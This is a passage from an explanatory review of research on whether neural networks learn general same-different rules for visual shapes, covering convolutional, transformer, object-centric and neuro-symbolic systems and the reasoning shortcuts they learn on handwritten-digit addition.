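Together, these results suggest that the networks were memorising the relative positions of the two patterns rather than the patterns themselves. There are 512 possible 3 × 3 patterns and about 560 trillion 7 × 7 patterns, so a network that memorised patterns should have done much worse on the larger ones. The number of relative positions grows with the area instead. For two 4 × 4 patterns, it rises from about 1,400 in an area 30 pixels wide to 6,300 at 60 pixels and 62,000 at 180.

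Kim and colleagues propose that the networks learn "subtraction templates", which are filters that add up the pixels in one region and subtract those in another, so that identical patterns cancel out. A template works for any pattern but only for one relative position, so the network needs a new template for each position. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured how well the networks learned and did not inspect their filters. But the difficulty disappeared when they put each pattern in a separate image, which fits the idea that the networks struggled to compare patterns that were far apart.

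### Deeper networks pass, until the drawings change

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the SVRT experiment with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The network reached high accuracy on all 23 problems with only 28,000 training pictures for each. The earlier failure therefore applies to small networks trained from scratch. Funke and colleagues add that comparing people's six examples with a network's million is unfair, because people start with a lifetime of visual experience.

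Their test pictures came from the same program as the training pictures. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) kept the rule of problem 1 but drew the shapes in nine new ways. They trained ResNet-50 ten times on the original curves and tested it on 5,600 pictures of each kind.

They report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen "same" picture higher for sameness than a randomly chosen "different" one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff above which the network answers "same".

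| Test pictures | How the shapes differ from the training curves | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No difference in kind | above 0.9 |
| Irregular, regular and open | Polygons, with a gap in the outline for "open" | 0.8 or more |
| Wider line | Irregular polygons with lines 2 pixels wide instead of 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Scrambled | Regular polygons; "different" pairs include a rearranged copy | 0.7 to 0.8 |
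| Random colour | Irregular polygons in a random line colour | 0.7 or less |
| Filled | Irregular polygons filled with black | 0.7 or less |
| Lines | Bent lines; "different" pairs are mirror images | 0.7 or less |
| Arrows | Arrows; "different" pairs have reversed heads | 0.7 or less |

The irregular polygons are a control. The wider, coloured and filled versions come from the same program with one feature changed, so their lower scores must come from line width, colour or fill. This isolates the cause better than the Euler Net test that changed colour and thickness together. One extra pixel of line width lowered the AUC. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026), a toolbox of vision tests that now includes these pictures, reports that people manage all ten kinds without training.

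A similar weakness appears in chart reading. *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers* (2026) tested how well vision transformers estimate quantities in charts and found that one of them, Swin, generalised poorly when the width, alignment or density of the marks changed.

Puebla and Bowers also tested whether the networks were misreading the new drawings. They trained the networks on all ten kinds of picture to judge whether the lower shape was to the left or right of the upper one, but still gave them same-different answers only for the original curves. The networks became nearly perfect at judging position, and the two ResNets now scored poorly on sameness only for lines and arrows. Their scores for random colours and filled shapes had risen out of the lowest band without any same-different training on those pictures, so unfamiliar appearance probably caused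 part of the original failure. The result for lines and arrows is harder to interpret, because a network can locate an arrow without detecting which way its head points.

### Does a mirror image count as the same?

The lines may also be an unfair test of a network trained only on the original curves. Two randomly generated curves are practically never mirror images, so the rules "identical" and "identical or mirrored" both give the right answers on the training pictures. A network that learned the looser rule would answer "same" to every pair of lines. That would be another case of underspecification, and the network could still have a general rule for comparing shapes.

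A later experiment by Puebla and Bowers largely rules out this explanation. They trained networks on all ten kinds of picture, including lines, for which mirror images are labeled as different. They then added one horizontal stroke to each line, which turned it into a pair of connected squares. The networks did poorly on these, mostly because they classified different shapes as the same. They had learned to tell mirrored lines apart, but not mirrored versions of a closely related shape.

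### Squiggles, characters, coloured shapes and photographs

Tartaglini and colleagues asked whether a different network, or different training pictures, would give a rule that carries over. They used four kinds of object:

- **Squiggles:** random closed curves like those in SVRT, with lines 3 pixels wide.
- **Characters:** handwritten letters and symbols from many alphabets.
- **Coloured shapes:** shapes with a colour and a texture. Two different objects differ in shape, colour and texture.
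- **Photographs:** real objects on a white background.

Each kind had 1,600 objects, with 1,200 for training, 300 for validation and 100 for testing. The program made 6,400 pictures for each of the three sets by placing two objects at random positions on a white canvas, and half of the pictures were "same". The researchers compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, starting each from random weights, ImageNet pretraining or CLIP pretraining. They trained every combination five times with different random seeds and reported the median.

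Without pretraining, both networks scored about 50% on new squiggles. ResNet-50 had fitted its training pictures almost perfectly, but by memorising them. The vision transformer with CLIP pretraining did best. The table shows its percentage accuracy for each combination of training and test pictures, with in-distribution results in bold.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs | Average on the other three |
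|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | **99.6** | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| Characters | 55.3 | **99.4** | 99.6 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | **100** | 100 | 68.5 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | **100** | 72.6 |

All four networks score above 99% in-distribution, so these scores don't indicate how differently the networks will perform on unfamiliar pictures. The two with perfect in-distribution scores generalised worst, so a developer who chose by in-distribution accuracy would pick one of them.

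Pretraining mattered as much as the training pictures. With ImageNet pretraining, the vision transformer scored 95.4% on squiggles after training on them, but averaged only 61.3% on the other three kinds. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, far more than ImageNet contains, and some captions may have included phrases such as "two of" or "same". Tartaglini and colleagues suggest both as possible reasons for the difference between the two kinds of pretraining, but didn't test them separately.

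The network's design also helped. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, averaged 83.9% on the other three kinds after CLIP pretraining and training on squiggles. A vision transformer can compare distant patches in its first layer, while a convolutional network can do so only in deeper layers. This may help the transformer match two shapes regardless of their relative position, which the small networks of Kim and colleagues struggled to do.

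### Why coloured shapes lead to a narrower rule

When two coloured shapes differ, their colours always differ too, so a network can get every training picture right by comparing colours alone. Squiggles are all black on white, so a network that compares only colours would call every pair "same" and score exactly 50%. A network trained on squiggles has no colour or texture to compare, so it has to use the outlines.

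Tartaglini and colleagues tested this explanation with pairs that matched in some respects but not in others. After training on coloured shapes, the CLIP vision transformer answered "same" for 89% of pairs that had the same colour and texture but different shapes. After training on versions of the shapes filled with solid grey, it answered "same" for only 2%. The training pictures never included a partial match, so answering "same" was consistent with what the network had seen.

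The network probably could have used outlines to compare the shapes. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), a study of how these networks separate objects from their background, found that most recent ones rely strongly on shape, even when textures are replaced at random. But training on coloured shapes didn't require the network to compare outlines.

Colour and texture don't explain the whole asymmetry, though. Training on the grey shapes, which have neither, raised accuracy on characters from about 56% to 93.3%, but accuracy on squiggles reached only 55.6%.

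One likely reason is that squiggles resemble each other more than the other objects do. The network seems to output "same" when two objects are similar enough, rather than when they match exactly. If it learns its similarity cutoff from objects that are easy to tell apart, it may classify two different squiggles as the same.

The AUC results support this for some of the failures. The network trained on characters was only 55.3% accurate on squiggles but had an AUC of 0.93. It ranked the pairs well and mainly had its cutoff in the wrong place, so a few labelled squiggles might be enough to correct the cutoff. The network trained on coloured shapes had an AUC of only 0.62 on squiggles, so moving its cutoff would help much less.

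Training on similar-looking objects is not enough alone, however. The researchers also trained the CLIP vision transformer on squares of random noise, which resemble each other even more than squiggles do. It scored about 97% on coloured shapes and photographs, but 65.1% on characters and 50.3% on squiggles. Comparing one small patch is enough to tell two noise squares apart, so the network could learn the training task without comparing whole outlines.

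### Photorealistic objects are an easier test of the rule

In all these pictures, two objects that count as the same are identical pixel by pixel, so a network could judge sameness by checking whether a few pixels match. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore made 1,024 realistic pictures of 3D objects on a table, seen from different angles. They rotated each object independently, so two copies of a mug could differ in almost every pixel.

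Without further training, the CLIP vision transformers had median accuracies of 80% to 90%, and the one fine-tuned on squiggles reached up to 95%. This is good evidence that they don't depend on exact pixel matches. The ResNets failed to generalise consistently.

But success on the realistic pictures doesn't show whether a network is using a rule about shape or one about colour, because the 16 objects differ in colour and texture as well as shape. The networks that trained on coloured shapes and photographs also did well on these pictures. The plain black squiggles are much less realistic, but they are a better test of whether a network can compare outlines. Even the network that trained on squiggles did less well on some of Puebla and Bowers's 13 test sets.

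### One run in five learned something else

The 97.8% average is based on medians. The median of five runs is the third-best score, so it would stay high even if two runs failed. Four of the five squiggle-trained runs scored nearly 100% on the other three kinds of picture, while one did substantially worse on all of them. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 62% (95% Wilson interval).

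All five runs started from the same CLIP weights and had nearly identical settings and training data. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, the only random element was how the training pictures were grouped into batches. So the order of the examples seems to have determined whether the network learned a rule that also works on new kinds of picture. Researchers would need to test each trained network on such pictures, since a good result for one run doesn't guarantee a good result for the next.

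### A different training method for the same pictures

According to Nautilus, Puebla thought in 2021 that convolutional networks alone were "very unlikely" to solve the same-different problem, while Funke warned against claiming that they couldn't. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) supports Funke's caution. The researchers trained small convolutional networks, without pretraining, on the original SVRT curves and the nine versions by Puebla and Bowers. With ordinary training, the networks mostly stayed at chance level even on the kinds of picture they had been trained on.

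The researchers then used the same pictures for meta-learning, which trains a network to learn quickly from a few examples. Each round works as follows:

1. The program picks one kind of picture and takes 4 to 10 labelled examples.
2. It makes a copy of the network and adjusts the copy's weights to fit these examples: φ = θ − α∇L(θ), where θ are the original weights, φ the adjusted ones, L the loss and α the step size.
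3. It tests the copy on three other pictures of the same kind.
4. It changes the original weights θ so that a copy adjusted in this way would do better on those three pictures.

Details that help with only the first few examples don't lower the loss in step 4, so this method favours features that carry over to other pictures. A network with six convolutional layers became almost perfect on the kinds of picture it had trained on. Gupta and colleagues then left one kind out of training at a time and tested the network on that kind. Accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten kinds, and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled polygons. Lines were the hardest, but accuracy on them was still consistently above chance.

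These results show that the convolutional design doesn't prevent a network from learning a fairly general rule, but they may not be directly comparable with those of Puebla and Bowers. If the final test used the same format as training, the network could adjust to a few labelled examples of the new kind before answering. ResNet-50 was given no such examples, and a few could be enough to correct a misplaced cutoff or to show that mirror images count as different.

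## Networks that separate objects before comparing them

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, small convolutional networks could judge whether two patterns were the same when each was in a separate image. Object-centric networks are designed to do this separation themselves, with one part that splits a picture into objects and another that compares them. Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, tested six such networks on shapes drawn in 13 new styles. On the same-different task, the best one averaged 79.8%. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 68.9%, although it scored 99.0% on the style it was trained on.

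### How slot attention splits a picture

Several of these networks use slot attention, a method that learns to find objects without labels showing where they are. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, use it as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid, with a list of features for each position.
2. The program creates a few lists of random numbers, called slots. Webb and colleagues use six or seven.
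3. At each position, every slot gets a score for how well it matches the features there. Softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. Each slot updates itself using the average of the features across the picture, weighted by its shares.
5. Steps 3 and 4 run three times.

If two slots score 2 and 0 at some position, softmax gives them shares of 88% and 12%. A slot's share can grow only if the other slots' shares shrink, and this competition tends to put each object in its own slot.

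Webb and colleagues train this part by adding a decoder that redraws the picture from the slots. The loss measures how far the copy is from the original. This part so learns to represent objects in the slots before the network gets any reasoning problems, and its weights then stay fixed.

### The relational bottleneck

A reasoning part that receives the slots themselves can memorise facts about particular objects, such as "two stars are the same". A relational bottleneck prevents this by passing on only how the objects relate. Webb and colleagues compute the relation between two objects as

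relation = (z₁W · z₂W) w

Here z₁ and z₂ are the objects' features, and W is a table of learned weights that selects which features to compare. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results into a single number. The weights w then turn this number back into a list. The network adds the positions of both objects so that the transformer, which does the reasoning, can match each relation to its pair of objects.

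Suppose a star has the features (0.6, 0.8) and a moon has (0.8, −0.6). Ignoring the weights, the dot product of two stars is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Two moons also give 1, while a star and a moon give 0. A rule that the network learns from stars, such as "1 means same", therefore works for moons too.

But a third shape with the features (0.8, 0.6) would give 0.96 when compared with the star. The bottleneck hides which objects the network is comparing, but the network still has to learn how similar two objects must be to count as the same. And if the perception part gives two different shapes the same features, no later step can tell them apart.

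### Six networks and four tasks

Two of the networks that Puebla and Bowers tested share a name. Webb and colleagues call theirs OCRA, for Object-Centric Relational Abstraction. Adeli and colleagues had already used OCRA for a different network, Object-Centric Recurrent Attention. Puebla and Bowers therefore rename the network of Webb and colleagues OCRAbs, and the rest of this section does the same. The six networks are:

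- OCRAbs, which combines slot attention with the relational bottleneck;
- SA-RN, which uses slot attention but passes the full slots to its reasoning part;
- OCRA, which looks at one region at a time and learns to redraw the picture from these glimpses;
- GAMR, which moves its attention from place to place, stores what it finds in a memory and then compares the stored items;
- RViT, a vision transformer that processes its own output several times;
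- CLIP-ViT, the kind of pretrained vision transformer that Tartaglini and colleagues had used.

The two vision transformers have no component designed to separate objects. Puebla and Bowers included them because earlier research had found that such networks can learn to group an object's features.

The four tasks come from research on animals and children:

- **Match-to-sample:** which of two lower shapes is the same as the upper one?
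- **Same-different:** are two shapes the same?
- **Second-order same-different:** do two pairs show the same relation? Two identical stars and two identical moons do, because both pairs are "same".
- **Relational match-to-sample:** which of two lower pairs shows the same relation as the upper pair?

Puebla and Bowers trained every network only on the SVRT curves, using 28,000 pictures for each of the first two tasks, 98,000 for the third and 196,000 for the fourth. Training stopped once accuracy on the validation set reached 99%, or after a maximum number of passes through the data. They repeated the training with ten random seeds, then tested the networks on the nine styles from their 2022 study and four harder ones: rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles.

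The table gives the average accuracy over these 13 styles in per cent. Chance level is 50% on every task.

| Network | Match-to-sample | Same-different | Second-order same-different | Relational match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| OCRA | 86.4 | 75.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |
| OCRAbs | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
| GAMR | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP-ViT | 72.2 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
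| RViT | 81.7 | 67.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| SA-RN | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

All six networks beat ResNet-50 on match-to-sample, four beat it on same-different, and only GAMR and CLIP-ViT beat it on the two harder tasks. On those harder tasks, RViT and SA-RN stayed at chance even on the training style, and OCRA reached only 75.8% and 63.4% on it. These three networks never learned the tasks well enough for their low scores on a new style to show a failure to generalise.

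Four networks scored 9 to 15 points higher on match-to-sample than on same-different, although the shapes came in the same styles. One possible reason is that same-different requires a similarity cutoff, which may not suit a new style, while match-to-sample only requires picking the more similar of two candidates. Reporting AUC as well as accuracy would help test this.

The effect of a style also depends on the network. In the same-different task, GAMR was least accurate on shapes filled with black, while CLIP-ViT did well on them. The filled shapes were therefore clear enough to compare, and GAMR failed because of what it had or hadn't learned.

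### Looking at the objects is not enough

Puebla and Bowers also made attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel influenced the answer. Their method gradually changes a black image into the actual picture and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. The ResNet-50 maps spread over the whole canvas. The maps for OCRA, OCRAbs, GAMR, RViT and, less clearly, SA-RN concentrated on the objects, even in many unfamiliar styles. The CLIP-ViT maps were more diffuse.

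These maps make it unlikely that most of the networks failed because they relied on the background. But they show only where the influential pixels are, not what the network computed from them. A network could base its answer entirely on two arrows and still compute the same features for both. The networks could be failing either to read the shapes or to compare them, and testing the frozen perception part with a classifier, as suggested for PGM, could help to tell which.

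In a further experiment, Puebla and Bowers trained GAMR, CLIP-ViT and ResNet-50 on nine styles at once and tested them on the four harder ones. GAMR and CLIP-ViT generalised best on match-to-sample, but accuracy fell clearly on the other three tasks. GAMR did best overall but still scored much lower than it had on the training styles.

Gupta and colleagues had more success with varied training, but they used meta-learning and did not include the four harder styles. CLIP-ViT's fine-tuning was also very short. The network reached 99% validation accuracy in the first pass through the data, and training then stopped. Longer training might have changed the rule it learned, although it was already making so few errors that there was little left to correct.

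### Why one CLIP transformer scored 97.8% and another 72.7%

Tartaglini and colleagues reported that a CLIP vision transformer trained on squiggles averaged 97.8% on three other kinds of picture. Puebla and Bowers trained the same type of network on similar curves, got 72.7%, and concluded that this cast serious doubt on the earlier claim. But most of the difference comes from the choice of test pictures.

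In an appendix, Tartaglini and colleagues also tested their network on the 13 styles of Puebla and Bowers, which the 97.8% doesn't cover. The network classified practically every pair as "same" in five styles (lines, rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles). Half of the pairs were different, so its accuracy on these five styles was about 50%. Even with perfect scores on the other eight, it would have averaged only (5 × 50 + 8 × 100) / 13 = 80.8%.

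The appendix reports AUC instead of accuracy, which makes some of these failures look milder. On connected circles, for example, AUC was well above chance because the network gave slightly higher scores to pairs that were the same.

In three of the five styles (lines, connected squares and connected circles), the "different" pairs are mirror images. In the other two, straight lines differ only in length, and rectangles only in height or width. The training squiggles do not establish whether mirror images or resized copies count as the same.

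Tartaglini and colleagues tested this by replacing the "different" pairs in their own pictures with mirror images. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on squiggles and from 97.7% to 51.6% on characters. They suspect pretraining contributed, because developers often show a network flipped copies of the same image. The CLIP transformer therefore seems to have learned a general rule for sameness, but a looser one than the test requires.

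This would also explain why CLIP-ViT did no better on match-to-sample than on same-different in Puebla and Bowers's tests. Match-to-sample doesn't require a cutoff, but a network that treats mirror images as identical would still perform at chance when choosing between a shape and its reflection.

That leaves a difference of up to 8 points between 80.8% and 72.7%. Several details could account for it:

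| | Tartaglini and colleagues | Puebla and Bowers |
|---|---|---|
| Line width in training | 3 pixels | 1 pixel |
| Object size in training | fixed | varied |
| Training pictures | 6,400 | 28,000 |
| End of training | after 70 passes through the data | at 99% validation accuracy |
| Reported score | median of 5 runs | mean of 10 runs |

Line width alone is an unlikely cause, because the network of Tartaglini and colleagues had a near-perfect AUC on polygons with thinner lines than its training squiggles. The stopping rule could matter more, because a network whose training stops at 99% accuracy may still have a cutoff that works only for the training curves. The averaging method also matters, since the one run in five that generalised poorly lowers a mean but barely affects a median. Neither study varied these details one at a time.

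### A shortcut in the icon set

Much of the evidence for the relational bottleneck comes from tests that use a set of 100 simple icons. In 2021, Webb, Sinha and Cohen used these icons to test the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), a predecessor of OCRAbs. ESBN, which receives each object as a separate image, learned rules such as "same" from a few icons and applied them almost perfectly to the others.

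Puebla and Bowers found that ESBN could handle new styles without comparing objects. They trained ten copies on pairs of SVRT curves, with each curve in the centre of its own image. The copies learned the task in fewer than 20 passes through the data and then scored perfectly on all 13 new styles. But when the curves appeared at random positions, ESBN could not learn the task at all.

Two centred copies of a shape form identical images, so a network can recognise them as "same" by checking whether the images match exactly. Training hardly changed the part of ESBN that processes images, which suggests that even its random starting weights were good enough for this check. Puebla and Bowers then showed trained copies of ESBN pairs of random noise images. The predicted probability of "same" was almost 1 for identical images, but fell to almost 0 when they inverted a single pixel in one image.

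Appearance tests can miss a network's reliance on exact matching. ESBN had no generalisation gap on any of the 13 styles, because exact matching works for every style, and the problem showed up only when the objects were moved.

In their 2023 tests of OCRAbs, Webb and colleagues made this shortcut much harder to use by placing all the icons in one picture and shifting each by up to 5 pixels in any direction. ESBN with slot attention scored 50.0% on same-different, though they attribute this mainly to the slots arriving in random order. OCRAbs scored 88.0% when trained on 5 of the 100 icons and tested on the other 95.

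### SLOT-DWN: comparing objects bit by bit

In November 2026, Eren and colleagues presented SLOT-DWN, which replaces the transformer in OCRAbs with small logic tables. It works as follows:

1. Slot attention extracts the objects. The program discards empty slots and sorts the rest from top to bottom and left to right.
2. The program compares each of an object's 64 features with five thresholds and writes a 1 for each threshold the feature exceeds. This gives 320 bits per object.
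3. For each pair of objects, a table with four rows takes one bit from each object, always from the same place in the code, and returns a 0 or 1.
4. Further tables combine these results, and the number of ones in the final output gives the score for an answer.

Suppose the thresholds for a feature are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A value of 0.6 becomes 11100, and a value of 0.4 becomes 11000. Comparing these codes with a table that returns 1 when two bits agree gives 11011, so the objects differ slightly in this feature. Two identical objects always give 11111, even if they are new to the network.

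When Eren and colleagues replaced the fixed wiring in step 3 with a learned choice of which bits to compare, accuracy on relational match-to-sample fell from 88.5% to 65.9%.

The table compares SLOT-DWN with OCRAbs after training on five icons. In "distribution of three", the first row of a puzzle has three icons, and the network picks the one missing from the second row. In "identity rules", the second row has to follow the same pattern as the first, such as ABA.

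| Task | Chance level | OCRAbs | SLOT-DWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | 50% | 87.95% | 98.59% |
| Relational match-to-sample | 50% | 85.31% | 88.49% |
| Distribution of three | 25% | 86.42% | 84.43% |
| Identity rules | 25% | 92.80% | 91.45% |

SLOT-DWN has a clear lead only on the same-different task. With only two training icons, it scored 85.3% there, compared with 66.5% for OCRAbs. Its reasoning step also needs far less computation.

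Eren and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts by choosing the correct answers in "distribution of three" at random. Accuracy fell to 23.8%, about chance level. But no network can predict random answers, whether it uses the intended rule or a shortcut, so this control doesn't distinguish between the two. An answers-only test, like those for matrix puzzles, would be a better control.

### How new were the held-out icons?

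Webb and colleagues trained the perception part on 180,000 pictures of Unicode characters, after removing the 100 icons and any characters that closely resembled them, so its training did not include the 95 test icons. Eren and colleagues reused this trained part for SLOT-DWN.

The icons were new but familiar in style, because the perception part had trained on many characters of the same general kind. Tartaglini and colleagues would count such a test as in-distribution. The task is difficult because there are few examples to learn from. With five icons, the same-different training set has only 40 pictures.

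This earlier training mattered at least as much as the bottleneck. When the perception part was not trained separately, the accuracy of OCRAbs fell from 85.3% to 58.7% on relational match-to-sample and from 92.8% to 53.5% on identity rules. Without the bottleneck, it fell to 63.6% and 76.6%, respectively.

OCRAbs did worse when the style changed. It scored 88.0% on new icons after training on 40 pictures, but 73.9% on the 13 new styles of Puebla and Bowers after training on 28,000. For the second test, its perception part had trained only on SVRT pictures, so the new styles were unfamiliar to both parts of the network. Training the perception part on all the styles, and the reasoning part only on the original curves, would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from misreading the shapes.

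Webb and colleagues also tested a larger change in appearance, using computer-generated 3D objects. They trained their networks on small and medium rubber cubes in four colours, then tested them on large metal spheres and cylinders in four other colours. OCRAbs scored 93.3% on relational match-to-sample and 77.1% on identity rules. A transformer that received the slots without a bottleneck scored 87.5% and 78.8%, so the bottleneck helped only on relational match-to-sample.

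### Card suits and stars instead of simple shapes

Eren and colleagues used a stricter test for their Relational Matrices, which are 3 × 3 puzzles with one object per panel and one to three rules about its shape, size, shade or rotation. All training puzzles used simple shapes such as rectangles, triangles and ellipses, and this time the perception part had also trained only on those shapes. The test puzzles used either the same shapes or new ones, including card suits and stars.

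The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with familiar shapes and then with new ones. Mondal and colleagues reached 39.3% on extrapolation in PGM with Slot-Abstractor.

| Network | One rule | Two rules | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMR | 83.7 → 79.0 | 76.3 → 65.7 | 74.8 → 66.1 |
| OCRAbs | 98.3 → 87.5 | 88.5 → 79.1 | 84.8 → 76.9 |
| Slot-Abstractor | 99.5 → 92.3 | 92.1 → 80.0 | 88.3 → 78.3 |
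| SLOT-DWN | 94.4 → 83.8 | 84.7 → 75.9 | 80.3 → 70.4 |

SLOT-DWN lost 9 to 11 points on the new shapes, about as much as OCRAbs and Slot-Abstractor, but it started from a lower score. Its logic tables therefore didn't make it more robust than the transformer-based networks. Eren and colleagues suspect that comparing only matching bits makes it hard to combine several rules.

To check what the object codes contain, they also trained a simple classifier to identify from the codes which feature a puzzle's rule concerned. For rules about size or shade, it was right at least 97% of the time with both familiar and new shapes. For rules about rotation, its accuracy fell from 64.8% with familiar shapes to 40.1% with new ones, and for rules about shape, from 57.0% to 44.7%. At least part of the loss on card suits and stars therefore seems to come from the perception part of the network. This would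 make sense, since that part had never needed to represent the rotation of a star.

The change is also fairly mild, since only the shapes are new, while sizes, shades and rotations keep the values they had in training. In PGM's extrapolation test, by contrast, the sizes and shades lie outside the training range.

### Longer tasks are a different kind of change

GAMR and OCRA both examine a picture in several steps. Madan, Haresh and colleagues found in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (July 2026) that working in steps can help with longer problems. In one of their tasks, a picture contains scattered switches, and the network has to decide whether an odd or even number of them are pressed. Their network looks at one small, sharp crop at a time, along with a blurred view of the surroundings. After each glimpse, it updates a memory and then chooses where to look next.

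After training on pictures with 2 to 10 switches, the network stayed highly accurate on pictures with up to 20. Both the small glimpses and the step-by-step memory were necessary. The same kind of network did much worse on the longer problems when it received the whole picture at each step. In a related task where the order of the switches matters, transformers that received the same glimpses also failed on longer problems.

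The network learned not only from the final answers but also from examples of where to look and from the state of each switch. Glimpses didn't help with every task. A transformer that received the whole picture did better at finding a particular letter among a growing number of distractors.

In these tests, the number of switches grows but their appearance stays the same. Success on longer problems is therefore no evidence that the network would still recognise a pressed switch drawn with thicker lines or in another colour.

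## Networks with logical rules built in

The object-centric networks had to learn both to read a picture and to compare its contents, so either part could cause a wrong answer. In a neuro-symbolic system, a network learns only to turn the picture into symbols, and logical rules written by people derive the answer from them. The rules are correct, but the network can still produce the wrong symbols. One such system, DeepProbLog, gave the correct sum for 98% of familiar pairs of handwritten digits while misreading more than half of the digits. On new pairs of the same digits, only 6% of its sums were correct.

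### How a fixed rule adds handwritten digits

The standard example uses MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits. The system receives two images, such as a 3 and a 4, and has to output the sum of the digits. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts of the system. The concept extractor is a network that estimates how likely each image is to be a 0, a 1 and so on. The inference layer then applies the rule, here addition.

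DeepProbLog adds the probabilities of all pairs of digits that give the same sum. Suppose the network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, and the second a 70% chance of being a 4 and a 30% chance of being a 9. The sum is then 7 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. It is 12 with probability 34%, because 3 + 9 (27%) and 8 + 4 (7%) both give 12. It is 17 with the remaining probability of 3%.

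The training examples usually give only the sum, because labelling every digit would take more work. The loss is −log of the probability of the correct sum, so training raises the probability of digits that add up to it. Addition has no weights, so training can't change it. If the system outputs 12 for a 3 and a 4, it must have misread a digit. Sphere Neural Networks also reason by a fixed procedure, but from statements instead of pictures.

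Two other common systems use the rule less strictly. Semantic Loss predicts the sum through a separate output and is penalised in training when the digits and the sum disagree. It doesn't apply the rule after training, so its sum can be right even if its digits don't add up to it. Logic Tensor Networks penalise violations in training using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. They then choose the sum that best fits the digits they have recognised.

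### Right sums from wrong digits

Suppose a system trains on only two pairs, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2, which both add up to 3. Its network reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 3 and 3 as 2:

| Pair | Digits the network reads | System's sum | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 (training) | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 (training) | 0 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

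The system misreads every digit but always gives the right answer in training. It even gets some new pairs right, such as 0 and 1, because the two errors cancel out.

Many other readings would fit as well. The digits the network reads for 0 and 3 only have to add up to 3, which allows four pairs. The same is true for 1 and 2, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible readings, and only one is correct. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call the other 15 reasoning shortcuts. A reasoning shortcut fits the training answers as well as any reading could, but its symbols don't match the true ones.

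This is also underspecification, this time of the symbols instead of the rule. People labeled one of the outputs "0", but nothing in training forces the network to use that output for zeros.

Adding the pair 0 + 0 to the training data would help, because the sum is right only if the network reads 0 as 0. With all 100 pairs of digits in training, pairs such as 3 + 3 leave only one correct reading for each digit, provided the network reads each image separately. A network that sees both images at once can still read 3 and 4 as 2 and 5, because its reading of a 3 can depend on the other digit. When Marconato and colleagues trained such networks on all 100 pairs, between 83% and 100% of the successful runs had learned a shortcut, depending on the system. No successful run had learned one when a single network read each digit separately.

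### Five digits and seven pairs

The training data may not include every combination. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested this case with two sets of digit pairs. The smaller, MNIST-Half, uses the digits 0 to 4, and its training data covers four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

A network must read 0 and 1 correctly to satisfy the first two sums. The other two still hold if it reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, a shortcut that *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) also uses as an example. The only other shortcut is to read 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2.

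The table gives accuracy in per cent for both sets. "Familiar" means new images of digit pairs that appeared in training, and "new" means pairs that did not. Label accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct, and concept accuracy is the share of symbols that are correct.

| Set and system | Sums, familiar | Digits, familiar | Sums, new | Digits, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog | 98 | 43 | 6 | 39 |
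| MNIST-Half, Semantic Loss | 99 | 43 | 1 | 39 |
| MNIST-Half, Logic Tensor Networks | 98 | 42 | 6 | 39 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 71 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 97 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 70 | 28 | 10 | 9 |

The MNIST-Half figures are almost exactly what the two shortcuts would produce. Counting both orders, there are seven familiar pairs, and 6 of their 14 digits are 0 or 1. A network that reads only 0 and 1 correctly therefore has a concept accuracy of 43% on these pairs. In the 18 new pairs, 14 of the 36 digits are 0 or 1, which gives 39%. The network gets the sum right for only one of the 18 new pairs, 1 + 1, which is 6%. Semantic Loss did even worse, probably because no training pair adds up to 2, so its separate output for the sum was never trained to give that answer.

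### Even and odd digits

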